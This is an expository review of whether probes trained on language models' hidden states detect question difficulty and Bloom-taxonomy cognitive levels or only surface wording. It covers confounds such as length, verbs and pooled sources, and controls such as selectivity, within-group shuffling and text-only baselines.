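# Whether probes of language models read question difficulty and cognitive demand, or only surface wording

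## What a difficulty probe measures and why its accuracy is ambiguous

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a label, such as the difficulty of an exam question, from the numbers inside a language model, while the model itself stays fixed. Researchers have trained probes since about 2015, at first to find out what neural networks store about grammar and word meaning. Since 2025, several groups have used them to predict two more abstract properties of questions, their difficulty and the kind of thinking they call for. If a probe succeeds, the model's internal numbers carry some information that correlates with the label. That information could be about difficulty itself, or about words, length and subject, which can also differ between hard and easy questions.

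### Hidden states, layers and the final prompt token

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to a token's vector: information from other tokens, which arrives through a mechanism called attention, and the output of a small network that works on that token alone. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, write the step in simplified form:

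x_(l+1) = x_l + Attn(x_l) + MLP(x_l)

Here x_l is the vector at layer l, Attn is attention and MLP is the small network. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models in their study, has 32 layers, so a 20-token prompt produces 640 hidden states to choose from, each containing 4,096 numbers.

Most difficulty probes read the hidden state at the end of the prompt. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the final prompt token has access to the entire question. Its hidden state is computed before the model writes any of its answer. In chat models, this token usually comes after the question, because the software wraps the user's text in a template that ends with a few markers. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, try every layer and each of these closing tokens,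 then keep the combination that predicts best on validation data.

Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, instead average the hidden states of all tokens in the prompt. Before the first layer, this average depends almost entirely on which tokens occur and how often, so a probe there can use little besides token frequencies.

### How a linear probe learns

Most of these probes are linear:

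ŷ = w·h + b

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. This gives the prediction ŷ = w·h + b, where w is the list of weights. Training chooses w and b so that ŷ is close to the true labels on a set of training questions. For a numerical label, researchers typically use ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. For a yes-or-no label, they use logistic regression, which converts w·h + b into a probability between 0 and 1. A probe for six categories has six sets of weights and picks the category with the highest score.

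A probe has to be scored on questions it did not see in training, because a linear probe with more weights than training questions can generally match any labels on those questions, even random ones. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) draws 500 questions from each dataset, while a linear probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state, often thousands. The paper therefore uses five-fold cross-validation, which splits the questions into five parts, trains the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test.

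Testing a probe on held-out questions guards against memorisation but not against a confound, a feature that varies together with the label. If long questions are harder throughout a dataset, they are harder in the held-out part too, and a probe that has learned only to measure length will still score well. Using a linear probe doesn't help much either. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes the usual argument for simple probes, which is that a more powerful probe might work out the property for itself instead of finding it in the model. But a weighted sum can pick up length and vocabulary as easily as it picks up any deeper property.

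### What counts as difficulty

Studies of "difficulty" train their probes on labels that measure quite different things.

Human-rated difficulty comes from how people performed on a question or how annotators rated it. The standard tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that puts the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, a collection of problems with difficulty scores, use this version (with d for difficulty, to keep it apart from the probe's constant b):

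P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(θ − d)))

The test-taker's ability is θ, and c is the chance of guessing right. On a question with five options, c is about 0.2, so a student whose ability equals the difficulty d succeeds with probability 0.6, and a student two units weaker succeeds with probability about 0.3. Fitting the model estimates d from the record of answers. For the collection's mathematics contests, that record is the published percentage of students who solved each problem. When difficulty is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a problem about two people frosting cupcakes at different speeds scores 0.13. A problem about how many distinct integers fit in a 16 × 16 table, with at most four distinct integers in any row or column, scores 0.78.

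The formula works for any kind of test-taker. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Ding and colleagues fitted it to the answers of thousands of language models. Those scores are therefore not human-rated, although they are in the same collection and on the same scale.

Model success rate is the share of attempts on which a given model answers a question correctly. It depends on the question, the model and the model's settings. It is also a noisy label when attempts are few. Lugoloobi and colleagues sample 50 answers per question from their smaller models but five from a larger one, which allows only six possible success rates.

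Reasoning length is a proxy for difficulty that can be measured without an answer key. Ishraq and colleagues take the logarithm of the number of tokens a reference model generates on a problem, averaged over two runs, whether or not the answer is right. This measures effort, but a problem can take many tokens either because it is subtle or because it involves a lot of routine arithmetic.

Bloom levels come from teaching. Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published a scheme for classifying educational goals in 1956, and a revision of 2001 gave it the form that probing studies use. Krathwohl (2002), in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy*, defines the six levels roughly as follows:

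- Remember: retrieve knowledge from memory.
- Understand: work out the meaning of what one reads, hears or sees.
- Apply: carry out a procedure in a given situation.
- Analyze: break material into parts and see how they relate.
- Evaluate: judge against criteria or standards.
- Create: put elements together into something new.

In Bloom's revised taxonomy, a learning objective pairs a noun, the content, with a verb, the thinking to be done with it. "What does the law of supply and demand state?" is a Remember question, while "How would you design an experiment to test the law of supply and demand?" is a Create question. The content is the same, but the verb sets a different task. Teachers' guides therefore list typical verbs for each level, though a verb alone does not determine the level. UC Davis' *Bloom's Revised Taxonomy of Cognitive Processes* lists "differentiate" under both Understand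 and Analyze.

The levels run from simple to complex, but Krathwohl allows them to overlap, so explaining something (Understand) can demand more than carrying out a routine procedure (Apply). A question's Bloom level also doesn't determine its difficulty, so a probe for one is no evidence about the other. For example, naming the signatories of an obscure treaty is a Remember task that nearly everyone would fail, while making up a rhyme for "cat" is easy but counts as Create.

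### Scores and baselines

Spearman correlation compares two rankings, here the questions ranked by predicted difficulty and by labelled difficulty. It is 1 when the rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits yes-or-no labels. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case (such as a question the model gets right) higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

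The chance level is the score expected from guessing: 0.5 for AUROC, 0 for Spearman correlation, and 16.7% accuracy for six equally common Bloom levels. Chance is a low bar, and a more demanding comparison is a text-only baseline, a classifier that gets the question's text or simple counts from it but none of the hidden states.

Many such baselines use TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to words that are rare across the dataset. In a set of 1,000 questions, "the" occurs in nearly all and gets almost no weight, while a word found in ten of them gets a high weight. TF-IDF ignores word order, so it represents "Is 7 a factor of 91?" and "Is 91 a factor of 7?" identically. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test for web-browsing agents, uses TF-IDF weights to list the words most typical of questions that five model runs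 all failed, but these words are only associated with failure and may not be what makes the questions hard.

### Three readings of a successful probe

A probe may rank held-out questions well by difficulty because it relies on surface features, which can be identified without understanding the task. These include particular words, length, punctuation, notation, and format. The hidden states must carry much of this information because the model needs it to process the text.

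The probe could instead be reading topic or meaning. A model may represent that a problem concerns number theory however it is phrased, and if most number theory problems in the dataset are hard, a probe can score well by assigning each question the typical difficulty of its subject. Such a probe detects more than wording, but it doesn't estimate how hard the particular question is. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) addresses this possibility by testing a difficulty probe on whole tasks absent from its training data, and Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, adjust for topic and prompt length.

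The strongest interpretation of a probe's accuracy is that the hidden state contains an estimate of difficulty that holds across topics and wordings, and that the probe decodes it. Claims that models "represent difficulty" usually suggest something like this.

Training does not favor a real difficulty estimate over a surface feature that predicts the labels equally well. Suppose the hidden state stores question length along one direction and a real difficulty estimate along a perpendicular one, and the two always rise and fall together in the training data. The probe can then make the same predictions from either feature or any mix of the two, and ridge regression selects the mix with the smallest weights. If both features vary by the same amount, each contributes half of the prediction. If length varies ten times as much in the hidden state, it contributes about 99%. The probe then scores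 perfectly while relying almost entirely on length, even though the model also contains a real difficulty estimate.

On real datasets, a probe's output is likely to reflect both question difficulty and surface wording, so it is often useful to ask how much of its score each accounts for.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Researchers fit the probe after the model is trained, and it plays no part in producing the model's output. As Belinkov stresses, the probe's score establishes a correlation between hidden states and a property, but does not show whether that property affects the model's predictions.

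What a probe reads is a separate question from whether the model uses it. A model might hold an accurate estimate of difficulty that no later layer uses. A probe that reads only question length may still have found something the model relies on, for instance in setting the length of its answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the general point, for probes of truthfulness, that learning whether a feature drives behaviour requires intervening on the model. One such intervention is steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Steering tests whether the model uses a feature, but by itself it does not show which of the three readings is correct.

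### What each reading predicts

The readings make different predictions when wording and difficulty don't vary together. For example, "What is the last digit of 3^4?" takes only a few multiplications, which give 81, so the answer is 1. "What is the last digit of 3^2026?" would take too many, so one has to notice that the last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1, and that 2026 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which gives 9. The second question is harder for most people, though the two differ only in the exponent.

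Conversely, rewording the harder question as "In which digit does three to the power of 2026 end?" changes the vocabulary and notation but not the task.

| What the probe reads | Wording changes, difficulty does not | Difficulty changes, wording barely does |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features | Prediction may shift | Prediction stays about the same |
| Topic or meaning | Prediction stays | Prediction stays |
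| Difficulty across topics and wordings | Prediction stays | Prediction rises for 3^2026 |

Rewording separates surface features from topic and difficulty, but only changing the exponent separates difficulty from topic. A convincing probe has to pass both tests. For questions about cause and effect, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) includes a similar test in its definition of what a model encodes. The probe's output must reverse when a small edit reverses the correct answer.

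The pair has a small confound, because 2026 has three more digits than 4, and a probe that had learned "big numbers mean hard questions" would pass. The question "What is the last digit of 1^2026?" controls for this. It is exactly as long as the 3^2026 version and contains the same exponent, but the answer is plainly 1, so a probe of difficulty should score it low.

The word "topic" is also imprecise. If it can mean something as narrow as "large powers that call for spotting a cycle", a probe that reads only topic would also tell 3^4 from 3^2026, making it harder to distinguish from one that reads difficulty. Testing on a subject absent from the probe's training data would still separate the two, because recognizing known problem types would not help there.

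These predictions depend on the label, and they hold for human-rated difficulty. If the label is instead the model's success rate, and the model answers both questions correctly on every attempt, a good probe should give them equal scores, even though equal scores would count against a probe of human-rated difficulty.

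## How the wording of questions gives away their labels

Researchers train classifiers on the text of questions alone to test how well wording predicts the labels. The results vary widely. Sentence length strongly predicts how hard a piece of English is for learners, while simple features of the text barely predict which questions medical students will get wrong. Bloom levels are relatively easy to predict, because teachers often signal them with particular verbs.

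### Length and vocabulary in language tests

Wording and difficulty are most closely linked when people find the language itself hard. *Ace-CEFR* (Kogan, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) contains 890 short English passages, averaging 12 words each. Language-teaching experts rated them on the CEFR scale, a European standard that runs from A1 (beginner) to C2 (expert). With the levels converted to numbers from 1 to 6, difficulty has a correlation of 0.67 with average word length and 0.70 with average sentence length in characters. Using the logarithm of sentence length raises the latter correlation to 0.75.

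A linear regression on three such averages has a mean squared error of 0.81, against 2.37 for always guessing the median level. Although the averages don't identify individual words, the regression does almost as well as an experienced teacher who had not worked on the original ratings, whose error was 0.75.

The formula makes the same prediction for "The cat is here." and "His ire is epic." because both consist of words with 3, 3, 2 and 4 letters, in that order, even though the first is at level A1 and the second at C1 or C2. A classifier that sees the words could still separate them, since "ire" and "epic" are surface features too. A probe that tells them apart must be using something other than length, but that may only be vocabulary.

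It's debatable whether length is a confound here, because the experts rated how advanced a learner would have to be to produce each passage, and long sentences make a passage harder to produce. Wording can also cause difficulty in other subjects. *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026) cites research by Hickendorff in which linguistic factors affected students' performance on mathematics tests even after controlling for mathematical complexity. A probe that reads such a feature detects a source of difficulty, but it may fail on questions that are hard for other reasons.

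### Predicting which exam questions are hard

*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) describes an early study of reading tests by Drum and colleagues, in which surface structure accounted for about three quarters of the variation in how many people answered each question correctly.

The difficulty of medical exam questions has proved much harder to predict. In 2024, the US National Board of Medical Examiners organised a competition at the workshop on Building Educational Applications (BEA). It released 667 retired multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), each answered by roughly 300 or more medical students. *Findings from the First Shared Task on Automated Prediction of Difficulty* (Yaneva, North and colleagues, 2024) reports that 17 teams predicted the difficulty of 201 held-out questions. Entries were scored by root mean squared error,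 the square root of the average squared error. Guessing the same average difficulty for every question scored 0.311, and the best entry scored 0.299, which is about 8% lower in squared error.

The same texts predicted response time much better. The best entry cut the error from 31.7 seconds to 23.9, which removes about 43% of the squared error. One likely reason is that longer questions take longer to read, whether or not they are harder to answer.

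The way the Board's questions are written may explain some of the gap. Under its guidelines, writers should leave out irrelevant and misleading material and avoid correct answers that are longer or more specific than the others. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, suggest that these rules remove much of the surface variation that could stand in for difficulty. More data doesn't help much either. They cite an earlier project with 12,038 USMLE questions, in which no single feature correlated with difficulty above about 0.11 and the full model reached 0.32.

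Xiong and colleagues also tested a simple baseline on the competition's questions. It used the length of the question and its options, the number of options, whether there was an image, and which of the exam's three steps the question came from. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.23 with actual difficulty, close to the winning entry's 0.25. On a licensing exam for physician assistants, a similar baseline had a correlation of only 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

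The text contains more information about difficulty than the baseline uses. Xiong and colleagues asked language models which of two questions would be harder for examinees, compared each question with at least 40 others, and turned the results into a ranking. Adding the best model's ranking to the baseline raised the correlation to 0.43 on the USMLE and 0.45 on the other exam. The models saw only the text, but they could apply medical knowledge to it. When word counts predict difficulty poorly, a probe therefore has plenty of room to do better, and one that did would be harder to dismiss as detecting only surface features.

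Modeling how people answer has also helped in mathematics. *Reasoning and Sampling-Augmented MCQ Difficulty Prediction via LLMs* (2025) describes a system that predicts how likely students are to choose each option, then uses those likelihoods to predict difficulty. On two sets of mathematics questions, its squared error was up to 28.3% lower than the baselines'.

How useful plain word counts are depends on the exam and even on which difficulty score is used. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024), in *Are You Doubtful?*, trained the same kind of model on TF-IDF features from three exams. The table compares their results with those above. The last column shows what share of a constant guess's squared error each text model removes.

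| Questions | Difficulty label | Text model | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short English passages (Kogan and colleagues) | Expert rating | Word and sentence length | 66% |
| University biopsychology (Zotos and colleagues) | Share correct | TF-IDF | 21% |
| Cambridge reading tests (Zotos and colleagues) | Item response theory score | TF-IDF | 10% |
| USMLE (Yaneva and colleagues) | Share correct, rescaled | Best competition entry | 8% |
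| USMLE (Zotos and colleagues) | Share correct, rescaled | TF-IDF | 1% |
| Cambridge reading tests (Zotos and colleagues) | Share correct | TF-IDF | −1% |

The Cambridge questions appear twice, with opposite results. They come from tests at levels from B1 to C2. If stronger learners take the harder tests, the share of correct answers can be similar at every level, while difficulty scores on a common scale would still be higher for the C2 questions. Word counts could then predict these scores by indicating the level of the test. This would explain the opposite results, but Zotos and colleagues didn't test it.

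In the biopsychology exam, the model predicted higher difficulty for questions that contained "visual" or "hippocampus", which indicate the topic. It predicted lower difficulty for questions with an underscore, which indicates the format because it marks a gap for the student to fill.

### Action verbs and Bloom levels

Wording gives away Bloom levels more readily because teachers' guides suggest verbs for each level, such as "define" for Remember, "compare" for Analyze and "design" for Create. A classifier that learns these associations can label many questions correctly without representing the thinking the questions call for.

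Word counts work well for classifying questions. In *Question classification based on Bloom's taxonomy cognitive domain*, Mohammed and Omar (2020) used 600 exam questions, 100 for each level of Bloom's original 1956 taxonomy, in which the lowest level is called Knowledge and the second Comprehension. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of a level's questions that the classifier finds with the share of its picks that are right. A perfect classifier scores 1. Plain TF-IDF with a linear classifier scored 0.83. Giving verbs five times the weight of minor words, and nouns and adjectives three times, raised the score to 0.87. Adding word vectors, which place words with similar meanings close together, raised it to 0.90.

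A Bloom probe with 80% accuracy would score well above the chance level of 16.7%, but on questions like these it might be picking up only the wording.

Words other than action verbs can also give away a question's label. *Applying Text Mining to Analyze Human Question Asking in Creativity Research* (2025) describes a neural classifier with about 80% accuracy on exam questions and lists the words that most influenced its predictions. "Compare" and "difference" pointed to Analysis, and "why" and "justification" to Evaluation. But "who" and proper names such as "Santiago" pointed to Knowledge, and "can" and "way" to Synthesis, the old scheme's nearest equivalent of Create. Banning the standard verbs would leave these other cues in place.

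Verbs are also an unreliable guide to a question's level. Stanny (*Reevaluating Bloom's Taxonomy*, 2016) compared 30 verb lists from websites and found that 45.5% of the 433 different verbs appeared under at least two levels. "Choose", "relate" and "select" appeared under all six. Newton, Da Silva and Peters (*A Pragmatic Master List of Action Verbs for Bloom's Taxonomy*, 2020) compared 47 lists used in British higher education and found 150 of 401 verbs under more than one level. They advised against assuming that a verb corresponds to a level. Rutgers' *Bloom's Taxonomy Verbs* repeats their advice to avoid verbs such as "select" and "explain", because institutions put the same verb at different levels.

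Some of this is disagreement between authors, but a verb's level also depends on its context. Stanny points out that recognising the definition of a technical term is a low-level task, while recognising a professional situation that creates a conflict of interest is a high-level one. Mohammed and Omar place "Define transferable skill" in Knowledge and "In your own words, how would you define transferable skills" in Comprehension.

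This limits what a classifier could do with the verb alone, but TF-IDF uses the whole question. In the last example, "own" and "words" reveal the label. Mohammed and Omar therefore kept some common words that text classifiers usually discard.

### Word counts and hidden states in seven languages

Kokot and Poelman (2025) compared text-only classifiers with probes in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*. They assembled 8,620 questions in seven languages and tried to separate yes-or-no questions from those that ask who, what, when and so on. The probes were small neural networks trained on hidden states from Glot500-m, a model that covers 511 languages. The classifier figures below are for the better of two TF-IDF classifiers, and the probe figures are for the best of the model's 12 layers.

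| Language | TF-IDF accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 97.4% | 85.7% |
| English | 83.6% | 97.3% |
| Finnish | 87.2% | 94.5% |
| Indonesian | 67.3% | 80.9% |
| Japanese | 64.1% | 82.6% |
| Korean | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Russian | 86.4% | 97.3% |

The probe outperforms word counts in six languages, so the hidden states contain information that word counts lack. In English, that probably includes word order, which distinguishes "Is it raining?" from "It is raining" and which TF-IDF ignores. Arabic often marks yes-or-no questions with a separate particle, and word counts beat the probe there by almost 12 points. The Arabic probe's score of 85.7% would look strong if compared only with chance, about 50%. Russian also has a question particle, but the probe does better than word counts there, so it's hard to predict how a baseline will do.

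Kokot and Poelman also predicted six measures of structural complexity and a combined score. The probes did especially well on the number of tokens, with an error of 0.004 against 0.032 for the better TF-IDF model. TF-IDF did better on the length of subordinate clause chains, with an error of 0.015 against 0.053 for the probes. These comparisons are rough, because the reported errors come from whichever language gave the best result.

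The combined score includes the number of tokens, so a probe can partly predict it from length alone. Even so, the probe's best error was 0.016, only slightly lower than the 0.017 for TF-IDF. Using such a score as a label for "complexity" confounds complexity with length.

### How a confound gets into a dataset

Some confounds are inherent in the subject matter. A problem with many conditions usually takes more words to state and more steps to solve, so longer problems tend to be harder, although some very hard problems fit on one line. Notation is also an imperfect sign of difficulty. An integral sign suggests calculus, which is harder than arithmetic for most people, but some integrals are easy, such as the integral of 1 from 0 to 1.

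The answer format can even change difficulty directly. Some of the biopsychology questions have three options and others have four, so random guessing succeeds 33% or 25% of the time. A probe that only counted options would correctly predict a difference in difficulty without using the content of the question.

Other confounds come from how the labels are produced. About 30% of Kokot and Poelman's questions were assigned a type by rules based on question particles, question words and auxiliary verbs. On those questions, a classifier can do well by relearning the rules. Netík and Martinková (2026), in *Response-Free Item Difficulty Modelling for Multiple-Choice Items with Fine-Tuned Transformers*, used a language model to estimate the difficulty of nearly 30,000 reading questions from the text. For the 787 questions that also had difficulty scores based on students' answers, the estimates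 correlated with those scores at only 0.48. A probe trained on such estimates might learn how another model judges difficulty, including any bias towards long words or passages.

Pooling sources can create a strong confound even if every label is correct. Suppose a researcher combines 500 questions from a school workbook with 500 from a mathematics contest:

| Source | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
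| Workbook | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Contest | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Most of the contest questions have dollar signs around their formulas, as is usual in the typesetting system LaTeX, and most of the workbook questions don't. A classifier that labels a question "hard" whenever it contains a dollar sign correctly labels 450 workbook questions and 450 contest questions, for an accuracy of 90%.

Its AUROC is also 0.90. If we draw one hard and one easy question at random, there is an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) that the hard one is from the contest and the easy one is from the workbook. The classifier ranks these pairs correctly. There is an 18% chance that both questions come from the same source, which produces a tie and counts as half a correct ranking. The total is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

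Computing AUROC within each source would reveal the problem, because the dollar-sign classifier gives all of a source's questions the same score and so gets exactly 0.5. Cross-validation wouldn't reveal this or any other confound, and neither would accuracy within one source, since 90% of the contest questions are hard. A probe with 92% accuracy on the pool would beat chance by 42 points, but it would beat the dollar-sign classifier by only two.

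Taking equal numbers of questions from each source doesn't help, because the example already does that. Netík and Martinková balanced their reading questions across middle-school, high-school and college exams in China so that no group would dominate. They also kept all questions about a passage on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that a model couldn't benefit from having already seen the passage. But if college questions are harder on average, a model can still score better by recognising the type of school.

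The collection by Ding and colleagues carries a similar risk because it combines contest problems scored from people's results with grade-school problems scored from language models' answers. A probe trained on both could do well by distinguishing grade-school word problems from contest problems. Deleting the dollar signs wouldn't prevent this, because a phrase such as "ordered pairs of positive integers" identifies a contest problem almost as reliably as they do.

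## Controls that separate a label from surface features

Deleting dollar signs leaves many other surface cues in place, so researchers use more general controls. Each control rules out some explanations of a probe's score, but not all.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The best-known control addresses a worry about the probe itself, which is that it might learn a task from its training examples even if the hidden states contain little that is relevant. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with part-of-speech tagging. A probe takes the hidden state of one word in a sentence and gives the word one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". They paired this with a control task that has arbitrary labels:

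1. Draw a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these tags and score it on held-out sentences.

The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on the control task

A probe can learn the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its arbitrary tag. On hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the network's accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes because it does nearly as well on tags with no linguistic content.

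Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer and that probes there use them to guess the tag, which may explain the higher accuracy.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the premise. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

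I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's errors give a lower bound on the mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, whatever the probe's size. On this view, learning a task is the same as finding the relevant structure. They also ask why a control should penalise memorisation, which is a large part of how people learn words.

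A model computes its hidden states from the text, so they can't contain more information about a label than the text does. The model can make that information easier to extract, however, and Pimentel and colleagues urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously. The text of a question already contains information about its difficulty, so the interesting issue for difficulty probes is whether a simple function, such as a weighted sum, can extract it from the hidden states.

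Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that control accuracy depends on the model's hidden states as well as the probe. A control task is supposed to measure what the probe can learn by itself, so the underlying model shouldn't matter. They trained probes to predict arbitrary tags from GPT-2's hidden states, then again after resetting all of GPT-2's weights to random values. A linear probe's control accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, and a neural network's from 69.6% to 45.7%. If one layer gives higher selectivity than another, the label may therefore be easier to read there, or the words may be harder to identify.

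### Why random labels don't remove a lexical confound

Many studies use a simpler control than Hewitt and Liang's, giving a random label to each example rather than each word. This control can't rule out a probe that relies on wording. Suppose a researcher has 600 exam questions, 100 for each Bloom level, and every question at a level opens with the same verb: "define" for Remember, "explain" for Understand, "calculate" for Apply, "compare" for Analyze, "judge" for Evaluate and "design" for Create. A probe that reads only the first word would identify every Bloom level correctly but predict random labels on held-out questions at about chance, so it would pass the control without reading cognitive demand.

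| Labels | Accuracy of the one-word probe | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Real Bloom levels | 100% | |
| A random level for each question | about 17% | about 83 points |
| A random level for each verb | 100% | 0 points |

When each question gets its own random level, nothing about a held-out question predicts its label, so every probe scores at about chance. The selectivity of 83 points would therefore be the same whether the probe read a single word or the kind of thinking required. This control can expose a faulty evaluation, such as one that scores the probe on its own training questions, but it can't detect a confound such as surface wording that varies with the level.

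Giving each verb a random level preserves the link between verb and label. If "design" is assigned Remember, all 100 "design" questions become Remember questions, and the one-word probe learns that as easily as it learned the real levels. Hewitt and Liang's original control also randomises labels by word. A selectivity of zero shows that the verb would have been enough, but it doesn't prove that the probe used the verb on the real labels.

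A probe can score far above a shuffled-label control even when word counts alone predict the labels nearly as well. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to sort 4,000 short descriptions of situations into ten emotions. The best probe scored 63.6% on real labels. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A TF-IDF classifier, which uses only weighted word counts, scored 54.6% on the real labels, achieving 83% of the probe's gain over guessing.

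### Shuffling labels within groups

A stricter control shuffles labels only among examples that share the suspected surface feature. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) provide an example in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had a model reason step by step and saved its hidden states. They then copied each state into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. Their probes predict that outcome from the copied state.

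States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by working out a state's position. To measure this, Mehrafarin and Konstas:

1. grouped the states by position, separately for each task and layer;
2. shuffled the real labels among the states at each position;
3. trained a control probe on the shuffled labels in the same way as the real one.

Shuffling the labels within each position preserves that position's success rate, so position still predicts the label exactly as well as before, but nothing else does. Across 25 tasks, the average AUROC was 0.836 with real labels and 0.552 with shuffled ones for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.796 and 0.532 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The real probe beat its control on every task for both models, though the smallest margin was only 0.042.

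This is good evidence that position doesn't explain the probes' success, but other features might. Because the shuffle also moves labels between questions, a probe that only distinguished questions with many successful states from questions with few would also beat this control.

The method is easy to apply to question difficulty. A researcher could shuffle difficulty labels among questions of about the same length, or Bloom levels among questions that open with the same verb. In the 600-question example, though, each verb occurs at only one level, so the shuffle would change no labels, the control probe would score 100%, and selectivity would be zero. For the same reason, no other analysis of those 600 questions can separate verb from level.

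### Text-only baselines and the limits of TF-IDF

A text-only baseline asks how well a classifier can do without the hidden states. The researcher trains it on the same questions as the probe, tunes it with equal care, scores it on the same held-out questions, and computes:

advantage = probe's score − text-only score

A probe's score is evidence of something beyond wording only if the probe outperforms a text-only classifier. How to interpret a large advantage depends on what that classifier was able to learn.

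TF-IDF classifiers ignore most word order and can't generalise from one word to another. For example, many training questions might begin "Design an experiment" and all be labelled Create. If "devise" and "study" never occurred in training, the classifier will have learned nothing about those words that helps it label a held-out question beginning "Devise a study". *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, accepted these limits because TF-IDF classifiers take little compute and are easy to inspect.

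A pretrained language model represents "design" and "devise" similarly because people use them in similar contexts. A probe that has learned to respond to "design" will also respond to "devise", and will beat TF-IDF on a question containing "devise" by recognising a synonym. The same applies to topics. TF-IDF has to learn separately that "integer", "prime" and "divisor" occur in hard questions, whereas the hidden states for all three probably share a component related to number theory. A probe can learn to use that component from a few examples without detecting how hard a particular problem is.

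*Contextual Embeddings* (Arora, May and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of representing words: hidden states from BERT, a pretrained language model; GloVe vectors, which place words with similar meanings close together but ignore context; and random vectors, which carry no information about how words are related. When the task was to sort questions into six types, BERT scored 95.8%, which was 6.0 points higher than GloVe and 10.3 points higher than random vectors. BERT still beat random vectors when it had only a quarter of the training questions. On movie reviews, it did so with 1/256 of the training data. BERT's advantage over random vectors generally shrank as the training set grew.

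In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF with 500 labelled examples of toxic and harmless text had an AUROC of 0.836, against 0.896 and 0.912 for probes on two language models. With about 5,000 examples, TF-IDF reached 0.904, about level with the 500-example probes. The gap at 500 examples was much larger on sentiment, where TF-IDF had 0.710 and the probes had 0.958 and 0.975. Lugoloobi and Russell drew 500 questions from each of their datasets, so a word-count baseline such as TF-IDF would probably be at a disadvantage there too.

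Beating TF-IDF is weak evidence that a probe reads something abstract. A stronger comparison uses several baselines of increasing power. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes models for the capabilities that a user's request calls for. Its baselines use single words, short phrases and E5, a separate model that turns whole sentences into vectors. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the targeted property 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for text-only baselines.

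A sentence-embedding baseline such as E5 accounts for synonyms and topics, so beating it is stronger evidence that a probe reads more than surface wording. A probe that only matches E5 may still read difficulty, because E5 is itself a pretrained language model and may represent difficulty too.

### Embedding-layer and untrained-model baselines

Another control is to probe the embedding layer, which comes before the first layer of attention, so each token has the same vector in every sentence. Averaging these vectors gives a kind of word count in which synonyms already lie close together, which makes it a useful complement to TF-IDF. If a later layer does better, similarity between individual words can't fully explain the result. In the study by Bollepally and colleagues, the embedding layer scored 54.5%, almost the same as TF-IDF, and the best layer scored nine points higher.

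Averaging over tokens is essential. Most difficulty probes instead read the final prompt token, which in chat models is usually a template marker. Its embedding is the same for every question, so a probe on that embedding starts at chance whether the label depends on wording or on anything deeper. The probe's score rises in later layers as soon as attention brings in any useful information from the question, including its length or its first verb.

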